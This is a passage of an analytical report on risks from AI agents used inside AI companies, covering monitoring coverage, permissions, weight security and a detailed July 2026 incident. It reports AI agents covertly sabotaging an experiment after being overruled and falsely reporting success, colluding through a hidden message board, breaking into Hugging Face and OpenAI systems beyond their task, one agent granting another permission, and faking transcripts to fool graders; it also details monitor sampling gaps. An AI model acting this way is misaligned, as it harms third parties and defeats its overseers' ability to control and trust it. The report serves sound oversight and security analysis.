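A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt the threat model. Current models forget things, contradict themselves and give away secrets, so it is hard to see how one could pursue a secret plan against its developer for months.

Anthropic largely agrees. It distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model has similar bad aims in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It has found no sign of dangerous coherent misalignment in either model. When its researchers deliberately gave an older, weaker model a hidden objective, the model readily disclosed it until they trained it intensively not to. This suggests that small accidents in training are unlikely to produce a model that can competently hide bad aims, though it is weaker evidence about much more capable models.

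A model may commit sabotage in response to its situation, without having wanted to beforehand. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company where an agent had objected to an experiment on another model. The project lead overruled the agent and restricted where it could post. In one run, the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported it as successfully completed. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. If she had not asked, the team would have believed that the new model included a modification it did not have.

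Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment covertly in 11 runs and interfered openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made one covert change. The other ten models made no covert changes in their 200 runs combined, but many interfered without permission and told the team. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs. Open interference is much less dangerous under Anthropic's threat model because the team can undo it, but the agent has still overridden the people in charge.

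These rates do not carry over to real companies. The researchers were looking for failures and developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have raised that model's rate. Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the suspicion doesn't obviously explain the behaviour. A result of no covert sabotage in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, by the statistical method the researchers used. Mythos Preview was not among the twelve models tested.

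A model can also cause harm without any wish to sabotage. Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview put a security weakness into code, it would most likely do so to get around an obstacle in some other task. Anthropic said something similar about a model running an unapproved copy of itself, for instance to escape a limit on its permissions. By contrast, poisoning training data, or doing enough deliberately poor work to set back safety research, would take a sustained effort that does little to help with ordinary tasks. The sceptic's objection is strong for those two pathways and much weaker for the others.

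The sceptic can still reasonably respond that a model that is only trying to finish its task has little reason to hide what it did, so someone should notice the damage and repair it. Anthropic makes the same point, and its evidence mostly supports it, since Mythos Preview usually overreached openly. But people can miss damage even when the model doesn't hide it. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged both exchanges, but a later filtering step did not pass them on to a researcher. Staff would probably notice missing jobs anyway, but they could more easily overlook a security check that an agent had weakened to get its work done.

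## Monitoring and review of internal agents

Companies use restricted permissions and code review to stop an agent's harmful changes, such as weakening a security check, before they take effect. They use logs and automated monitoring mostly to find harm afterwards, which only helps if somebody receives the warning and acts on it, for example by undoing the change.

### Permissions and code review

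Permissions apply before an action runs. A sandbox that blocks internet access does so whatever the agent's reason for connecting, so it can stop honest mistakes as well as deliberate misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to tighten such limits because it had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

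Permissions offer less protection against misuse of access that the agent needs for its job. An agent that maintains training code, for example, has to be able to change it. The company also has to configure every sandbox correctly. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, but it found configuration mistakes that models had made use of. None of these mistakes led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

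Code review happens just before a merge and covers only the proposed change. That change may not show the commands the agent ran while making it, and some harmful actions, such as deleting files or starting an experiment, never become a proposed change. Anthropic also runs an automated review of changes to infrastructure code before merging them.

Human review can fail even when automated checks detect a problem. This happened with Anthropic's training environments, the automatically scored tasks that a model attempts during reinforcement learning. By spring 2026 the company was making environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. But in some cases human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false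 alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Reviewers can easily fall into this habit when most warnings are false, because dismissing a warning is then usually correct.

### How much the monitors read

A log records what an agent did but doesn't prevent it, and people can read only a small part of the logs when agents work at this scale. Anthropic therefore has other Claude models read records of internal use and flag suspicious behaviour. This is called offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's post about the company's report, gives the coverage rates as of mid-July.

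| Internal use | What the monitor reads | Share it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Instructions and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Instructions and output | 0.2% |
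| Everything else | Instructions and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

An agent's output may not show what the engineer asked for, so a monitor that reads only the output may not reliably distinguish authorised deletions from unauthorised ones. The monitor that also reads the instructions has this context but checks a smaller share of the output. Still, it receives roughly half of the text from agent tools at some point, presumably because each check includes earlier parts of the session.

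Sampling is much better at finding repeated behaviour than single actions. If a company checks each exchange independently with probability s, and an agent misbehaves in k exchanges, the chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)^k. At a 25% sampling rate, the chance is 94% for ten bad exchanges. At a 0.2% rate, it is 0.2% for a single bad exchange, 2% for ten, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000.

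On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being evaluated in a third party's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. According to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact.

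Anthropic found the three incidents only because a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. This leads thezvi to doubt Anthropic's assurance that it would notice if its models were badly misbehaving. The objection is a good one, but thezvi appears to overstate the scale by saying that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Representative Greg Casar, that is the number of runs the company reviewed. Casar's office also complains in the letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones.

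By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The announcement gave no new percentages.

Monitoring can't catch sabotage in activity that isn't logged. In a case from the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start further agents without the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. Anthropic's risk assessment depends on distinguishing mistakes from sabotage, which it couldn't do with certainty in this case. New blocking controls would very likely have prevented the incident, but as of the August report,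 offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

### From a warning to a response

A second automated stage at Anthropic filters out likely false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers, who review them by hand. The monitor correctly flagged the two mass deletions by Mythos Preview, but this second stage did not pass them on.

The whole system can be weaker than any one stage. Suppose the monitor reads 25% of harmful actions and flags 90% of those it reads, the filter keeps 90% of the flagged cases, and researchers correctly judge 90% of what reaches them. The system then catches 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 18%, of harmful actions. The published coverage rates correspond only to the first number, the share the monitor reads.

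Published rates of misbehaviour need the same caution because they include only what monitoring caught. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's process in more general terms. It lists automated monitoring, staff reports, user feedback, and notices from regulators or the press among the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident. The company then judges the incident's severity, alerts the relevant teams, investigates the cause and extent, and considers whether it has to tell the authorities. For an unreleased model, nearly all detection has to come from staff and automated monitoring. Staff also need a safe way to raise concerns. In 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for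 reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible breaches.

### Blocking an action or finding it afterwards

After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious) for its test environments. If a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An offline monitor might spot the same attempt, but only after it had succeeded.

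Blocking has drawbacks too. The classifier has to decide quickly, from what the agent has done so far, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A reviewer who reads the whole session afterwards may notice that a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to something worse. A company needs both, and should rely more on blocking where it couldn't repair the damage, as with stolen model weights. Anthropic says it uses sandboxes or real-time classifiers for its most autonomous internal agents. Blocking is most useful for these agents because nobody is watching each step.

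Blocking is trickier during training, because a model that is penalised only when a monitor catches it may learn to avoid getting caught while continuing to misbehave. Anthropic added a similar classifier to its riskier training environments but modified it to avoid creating this incentive.

### When AI systems review AI work

Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to monitor agents that include newer and more capable Claude models. The company has more experience with its older models, which is an advantage in a monitor. But an older model may not understand what a stronger one is doing, and it may share some of the stronger model's blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful changes will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. If they miss the same changes, the second reviewer catches nothing extra. Models that one developer has trained in similar ways probably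 fall between these two cases.

Researchers can check the 50 flagged cases a week to learn how many warnings were false, but not how many harmful actions the monitors missed. To estimate that, a company must have people read a random sample of unflagged sessions, or plant faults and count how many the system finds.

Another check at Anthropic had the same weakness. The company examined a sample of training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, but looked only for conflicts that Claude itself could detect. In October Anthropic said it no longer ran this check routinely because it had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a fair reason to drop a redundant check, but if all the reviews rely on similar models, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

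Outside testers can help find weaknesses in monitoring. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents at four companies still had to write out their reasoning for the most complex tasks, which lets monitors read it, but that monitoring had significant gaps. Such tests provide evidence only about the parts of a system they cover. Three days after publishing its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that testers had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system.

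AI review can still produce useful criticism. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's own review of the report, and thezvi notes that the review raised a concern about how far Anthropic could trust its alignment tests. A person can judge that criticism on its merits without trusting Claude, but a Claude review that finds no problem is much harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers at the research-automation threshold consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence in their risk assessments, since AI systems may by then be doing much of the underlying research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it alone. But Anthropic's models already filter the evidence about other models, so some of the same caution makes sense now.

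### Whether oversight is getting harder

*Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight may change as models improve. It covers auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* argues that the quality of this oversight will determine how far people can trust AI systems with longer and more autonomous tasks. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

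Monitoring matters more for internal use because internal use can begin before an audit is complete. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its former safety targets, includes a goal under which a senior official "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use while the audit continues. The company retired the goal in October, but the practice may not have changed. Starting early can be reasonable because internal use has exposed behaviour that tests missed, but the company then depends on monitoring to notice such behaviour.

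Monitoring depends on models being bad at hiding what they do. Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, partly because they struggle to do complicated reasoning without writing it down. The August report concedes, as thezvi points out, that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The claim looks plausible for current models but is likely to become less so as they improve. OpenAI has planned for that possibility by including reliable evasion of detection, even by monitors that read a model's reasoning, among the signs of the second loss-of-control tier in its framework.

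### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic's most ambitious plan is to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. It plans to keep central records of all critical development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. It would also look for signs that somebody had manipulated its models' training.

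The goal was still open when Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026, and the target date was still 1 January 2027, as in the May version. Anthropic has made progress on a related effort to verify which model produced a given output, and it now signs all the output its models produce internally. Signing could help reveal tampering, but it doesn't show whether the model's actions were acceptable.

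Complete records would fix the problem in the deleted-jobs case, where Anthropic had no records to investigate. They would not by themselves fix poor filtering or stop reviewers from dismissing correct warnings. AI monitors would also have far more material to search, and people would see a smaller share of it unless the company expanded human review.

In the Responsible Scaling Policy, this plan appears under the research-automation threshold. For the risk category it already applies to its current models, Anthropic plans to describe its monitoring in its Risk Reports, with no minimum level of coverage. The roadmap partly makes up for this, because its deadline doesn't depend on a model crossing the threshold. But Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets, not hard commitments, so it could miss the January date and keep using its agents as before.

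## Theft of model weights by an agent

A company can often repair sabotage that it discovers late, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Safeguards that run on the developer's computers, such as filters that block dangerous requests and logs that reveal misuse, do not cover a copy run elsewhere. Training also teaches a model to refuse some requests, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that somebody who holds the weights may be able to undo that training.

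Using a stolen model costs far less than building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and puts the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that price, 100,000 words would cost at most 67 cents. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but RAND thinks the weights might reveal it.

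A company can revoke access to a model much more easily than it can recover stolen weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes because the contractors had never taken the weights.

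### Who might take the copy

An outsider has to break into the company to reach the weights, while an employee may already have access to them. Agents add two more ways the weights could be stolen. An attacker could use prompt injection, hiding instructions in something an agent reads, to make the agent use its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. A model could also try to copy its own weights out of the company on its own initiative, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

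A hijacked agent and an agent pursuing its own goal could look much the same in the company's logs, because both act with credentials the company issued. But they call for different remedies. Training a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources helps against hijacking but does little about a model pursuing its own goal.

After stealing its weights, a model acting alone would also have a harder time than someone who had hijacked an agent. The hijacker may have a data centre ready, but the model would have to find powerful enough hardware and keep running on it without human help. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assesses "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as a single pathway. Autonomous operation looks like a serious obstacle unless the model finds a willing accomplice.

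RAND listed 38 ways attackers might get at model weights. The list includes prompts that trick a system into running an attacker's code, but it leaves out other kinds of prompt injection, which RAND considered less likely to play a part in weight theft. Leaving them out was reasonable in 2024, when most models mainly answered questions. But a coding agent runs code as part of its job, so an attacker who controls its instructions may not also need a software flaw.

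The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes Anthropic's economic argument that hijacking agents is hard. If attackers could do it reliably, they would already be doing it to get free computing for ordinary work, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has managed this on a significant scale. Anthropic was discussing hijackers who want help with biological weapons, which takes sustained use. The argument is weaker for weight theft, because an attacker might need to succeed only once and a government might value the weights far more than free computing.

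### Security levels built around human attackers

RAND's five security levels, developed partly from interviews with 32 experts, are the usual standard for weight security. Each level describes the attackers that a system could likely stop, ranked by their resources and skill. Google's framework uses these levels to recommend how well the industry should protect models that reach the framework's critical thresholds, and adds its own level, 2+.

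| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Threshold for which Google's framework recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None, but it is the baseline for 2+ |
| 2+ | As level 2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Substantial acceleration of AI progress |
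| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Full automation of any Google team working to improve AI |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

RAND left insiders out of level 2, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It judged level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

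Google sets these levels by weighing the harm from a theft against how much the security would hinder innovation. It recommends only level 2+ for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, even though such a model might interest well-resourced states, because defenders could adapt and use automation too. A model that accelerates research gets level 3, since a thief could use it to build more powerful models. Google doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects much of the acceleration to come from the company's systems and workflows, which the thief would not get with the weights. It recommends level 4 for full automation of research, provided the whole industry adopts that level.

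Google can also proceed without the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If those companies' security is weak, matching it offers little reassurance.

According to Google's framework, protecting weights from thieves also protects against a model exfiltrating itself. But Google acknowledges in a footnote that RAND's scheme "is not specifically designed to address this case", and says it uses the scheme because it is the most useful reference available. Google has a lower threshold for models whose stealth and situational awareness might let them undermine human control, and at that threshold it asks only for "adequate" security, without naming a level. A model could therefore be good enough at evading oversight to make self-exfiltration a realistic concern without triggering level 3.

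### What Anthropic and OpenAI commit to

Anthropic calls its current set of protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It originally designed the security part to stop most insiders, with an exception for highly sophisticated ones working for a state. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any sophisticated insider and any insider compromised by a state.

It gave separate reasons for weapons and for AI research. The weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) was more likely than theft to make that possible, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. For AI research, the main danger was sabotage inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

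One thief can give a model to many users by posting it online, which weakens the point about numbers of users. The point about employees doesn't apply to agents. If a company's agents can reach the weights and the model is skilled enough to take them, every session is a possible insider threat. Anthropic has since accepted that self-exfiltration belongs in its risk assessments.

The exclusion still applied in August 2026. According to the blog post, Anthropic said in its Risk Report that its protections were meant for cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and that sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers were out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop those attackers. Delaney and colleagues also note that leading developers have acknowledged that their current defences can't stop sophisticated insiders. The exclusion means that Anthropic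 doesn't claim it would stop such insiders, not that it has no defences against them.

The Risk Report lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave, two-party approval for access to weights, lists of permitted programs, hardware security keys, separated networks and central monitoring. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell which controls have known weaknesses. Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it is adding computing sites whose security varies and because stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as it closes off other ways to misuse its models.

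Under the Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also says that developers whose models reach the research-automation threshold would likely need security roughly at RAND's level 4 and controls that bind even the chief executive, but this is a recommendation for the whole industry, not a commitment by Anthropic. The policy does not specify a RAND level for the risk category that Anthropic already applies to its current models.

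OpenAI publishes a list of protections without saying which attackers they are meant to stop. It encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access through measures such as multi-factor authentication, multi-person approval and detailed logs. Only authorised staff can use the interfaces to those weights, and OpenAI rate-limits them. It screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity inside the company, and tests its defences with internal and outside assessors.

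According to the same list, OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections by default. This measure appears under "Insider threats", beside staff screening, which makes sense if the model is a potential insider. The restriction is probably the most useful item on the list against self-exfiltration, but "by default" allows for exceptions, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of its agents have them.

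### How well the standards fit an agent with valid credentials

Security specialists increasingly describe agents as insiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that agents deployed inside an organisation could pose insider threats. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can be indistinguishable in practice from a human insider, and that programmes for detecting insiders have not yet adapted.

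In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of level 5, the most demanding standard for weight security, with input from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They call models that might exfiltrate themselves "a distinct form of insider threat", but say that this version, too, has no measures specific to misaligned AI. They expect defences against states to cover much of the same ground.

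Limits on transfer speed should work equally well against a spy, a hijacked agent and a model acting alone, because they act on the data. RAND points out that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice and slow down. One terabyte takes under three hours to transfer at 100 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

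Controls that depend on knowing a person are much less suited to models. Thiergart and colleagues would vet the most trusted staff by interviewing them and their references. The nearest equivalent for a model is behavioural testing, which companies admit has missed problems. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters many employees, but there is no reason to assume it would deter a model. Requiring two parties to approve a request still helps if one is a person who understands it, but the second approval adds little if both are copies of the same model.

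Standards for people also rely on keeping the number of insiders small. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, though others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. A company that runs thousands of agent sessions could not apply that limit to them, but it can make sure that agents almost never need direct access. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require reading the weights freely, so staff and agents can work through an interface that makes copying difficult.

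Agents that write the software for training and running models are the difficult cases, because that software has to handle the weights. Even if the agent never accesses the weights, its code will once the company merges it. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run, and would have AI models carry out their experiments elsewhere. This approach relies heavily on code testing. They also warn that current AI chips cannot prevent someone from stealing weights through a combination of individually authorised operations. An agent with valid credentials presents this kind of problem.

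### Tests and real events

There is no public record of a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into systems and broken out of containment, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

A test of self-exfiltration can only partly fill this gap. Researchers might give an agent a dummy file labelled as its weights and a reason to copy it. If the agent copies the file, they learn something about its propensity to do so in that situation, but not whether it could get past a company's real protections. Human testers can check those protections by trying to steal the weights, but their success wouldn't show that any model would attempt a theft.

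In July, Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI's models had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Later that month, AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs, models took action against real targets on the internet, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and removed its normal safeguards. These events are good evidence that agents will attack systems nobody asked them to attack, but weaker evidence about self-exfiltration, for which an agent would need both a reason to leave and a way past the controls that protect the weights.

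Model weights have leaked before without help from agents. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

The lack of a known case is somewhat better evidence that agents haven't stolen weights than that they haven't committed sabotage. A small harmful change to code can go unnoticed for months, but a company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a decent chance of spotting the transfer of several terabytes. Leaks of research know-how are harder to spot. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. It is also harder to restrict an agent's access to know-how than to weights, because an agent that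 works on a company's research code has to read some of the company's best ideas.

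## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, also broke into OpenAI's own research computers. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on both break-ins. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, came out the same day.

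The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, not doing routine engineering. Each had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to learn how capable a model is and what safeguards it needs, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models to exploit software flaws.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

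### Two months of warnings

The trouble started during training in May. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, many of them without internet access, but they installed software from a shared internal service. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on the service asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet through the service.

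OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before the attack. In late May an internal team saw some instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the software service, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and responders found signs of the administrator access the next day.

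OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But responders had identified the board eight days before the rebuild began. OpenAI's detection had worked at least partly. The larger failure was that the warnings didn't reach people who understood them and would stop the runs.

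### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents, and some of them soon built a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

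The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and used them to help break into the company's systems on 11 July. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. They ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories and some other private data.

Wijk and colleagues explain that most of these agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they weren't mainly after the answers. They had read the ExploitGym research paper and believed that an automated grader would also check how they got the flag. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the grader worked, so that they could fake a legitimate solution.

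OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Both motives were probably present, but the investigators' account better explains why agents kept going after they had the answers. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags without attacking anyone.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

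In one case, an agent paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A company that lets one agent approve another's risky actions could have the same problem.

### The break-in at OpenAI

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

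On 19 July, agents in two evaluation runs broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure. One run used a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra. Its agents regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so what the earlier agents had done remained a risk after their sessions ended.

The agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took over parts of the test environment. OpenAI says this break-in did not contribute to the one at Hugging Face and did not affect customer data.

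OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, before the agents had read the secrets or gained control of the cluster. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. The agents did some of their most serious damage while people were still investigating, which illustrates the limits of monitoring that only raises an alert.

On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

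OpenAI does not report that the agents stole or looked for model weights, but administrator access inside a leading AI company could be a step towards stealing them.

### How much the outside investigation could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their investigation to 26 June through 13 July. That left out the first message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. Their remit also excluded judging OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI to explain how it missed the early warnings. Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on its side of the attack in July, according to Fortune (2026).

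OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that when deciding how to write the report, they took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

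The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of the material. This let them finish the investigation in six days, but some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The model made errors in its analysis and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

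At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, were also unreliable because agents had made it look as though they ran one command when they had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests of the technique, and the agents were trying to fool the grader, not people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI means different records.

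If agents can alter the record of their actions, a monitor that reads only that record may miss the deception. In this case the agents' written reasoning would have revealed it, because they discussed the deception openly there and showed no interest in altering their reasoning.

METR says a full investigation would also have to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's fixes address them. The investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

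### What OpenAI changed

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away its weights. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also restricted network access from its research computers and required stronger sandboxes for high-risk work.

The biggest change to monitoring was wider coverage. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these evaluations. Anthropic had also overlooked evaluations in its monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

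OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack, so they may be worse at catching behaviour nobody has seen before.

An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule may matter more than better detection, because it limits how long an evaluation can continue while people work out what an alert means.

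In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. OpenAI had reasons to remove some of its usual safeguards for a test of maximum ability, but it then needed much stronger containment than it had.

### The model's self-improvement rating

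In its published accounts of the incident, OpenAI does not give the research model's rating for AI self-improvement. The Critical rating in August was for cybersecurity and applied to Astra, a later model. Wijk and colleagues asked whether OpenAI had deployed the models internally or used them only for testing, but OpenAI removed some of the context on how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI says only that a small number of its staff used the model for internal research.

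Critics therefore can't cite the break-in as a proven case of a model below the research-automation threshold causing serious harm. But the harm didn't depend on the ability to automate AI research. The agents needed hacking skill, a lot of computing time, a shared service with security flaws and a reason to look for a way around their task, none of which a self-improvement rating measures directly.

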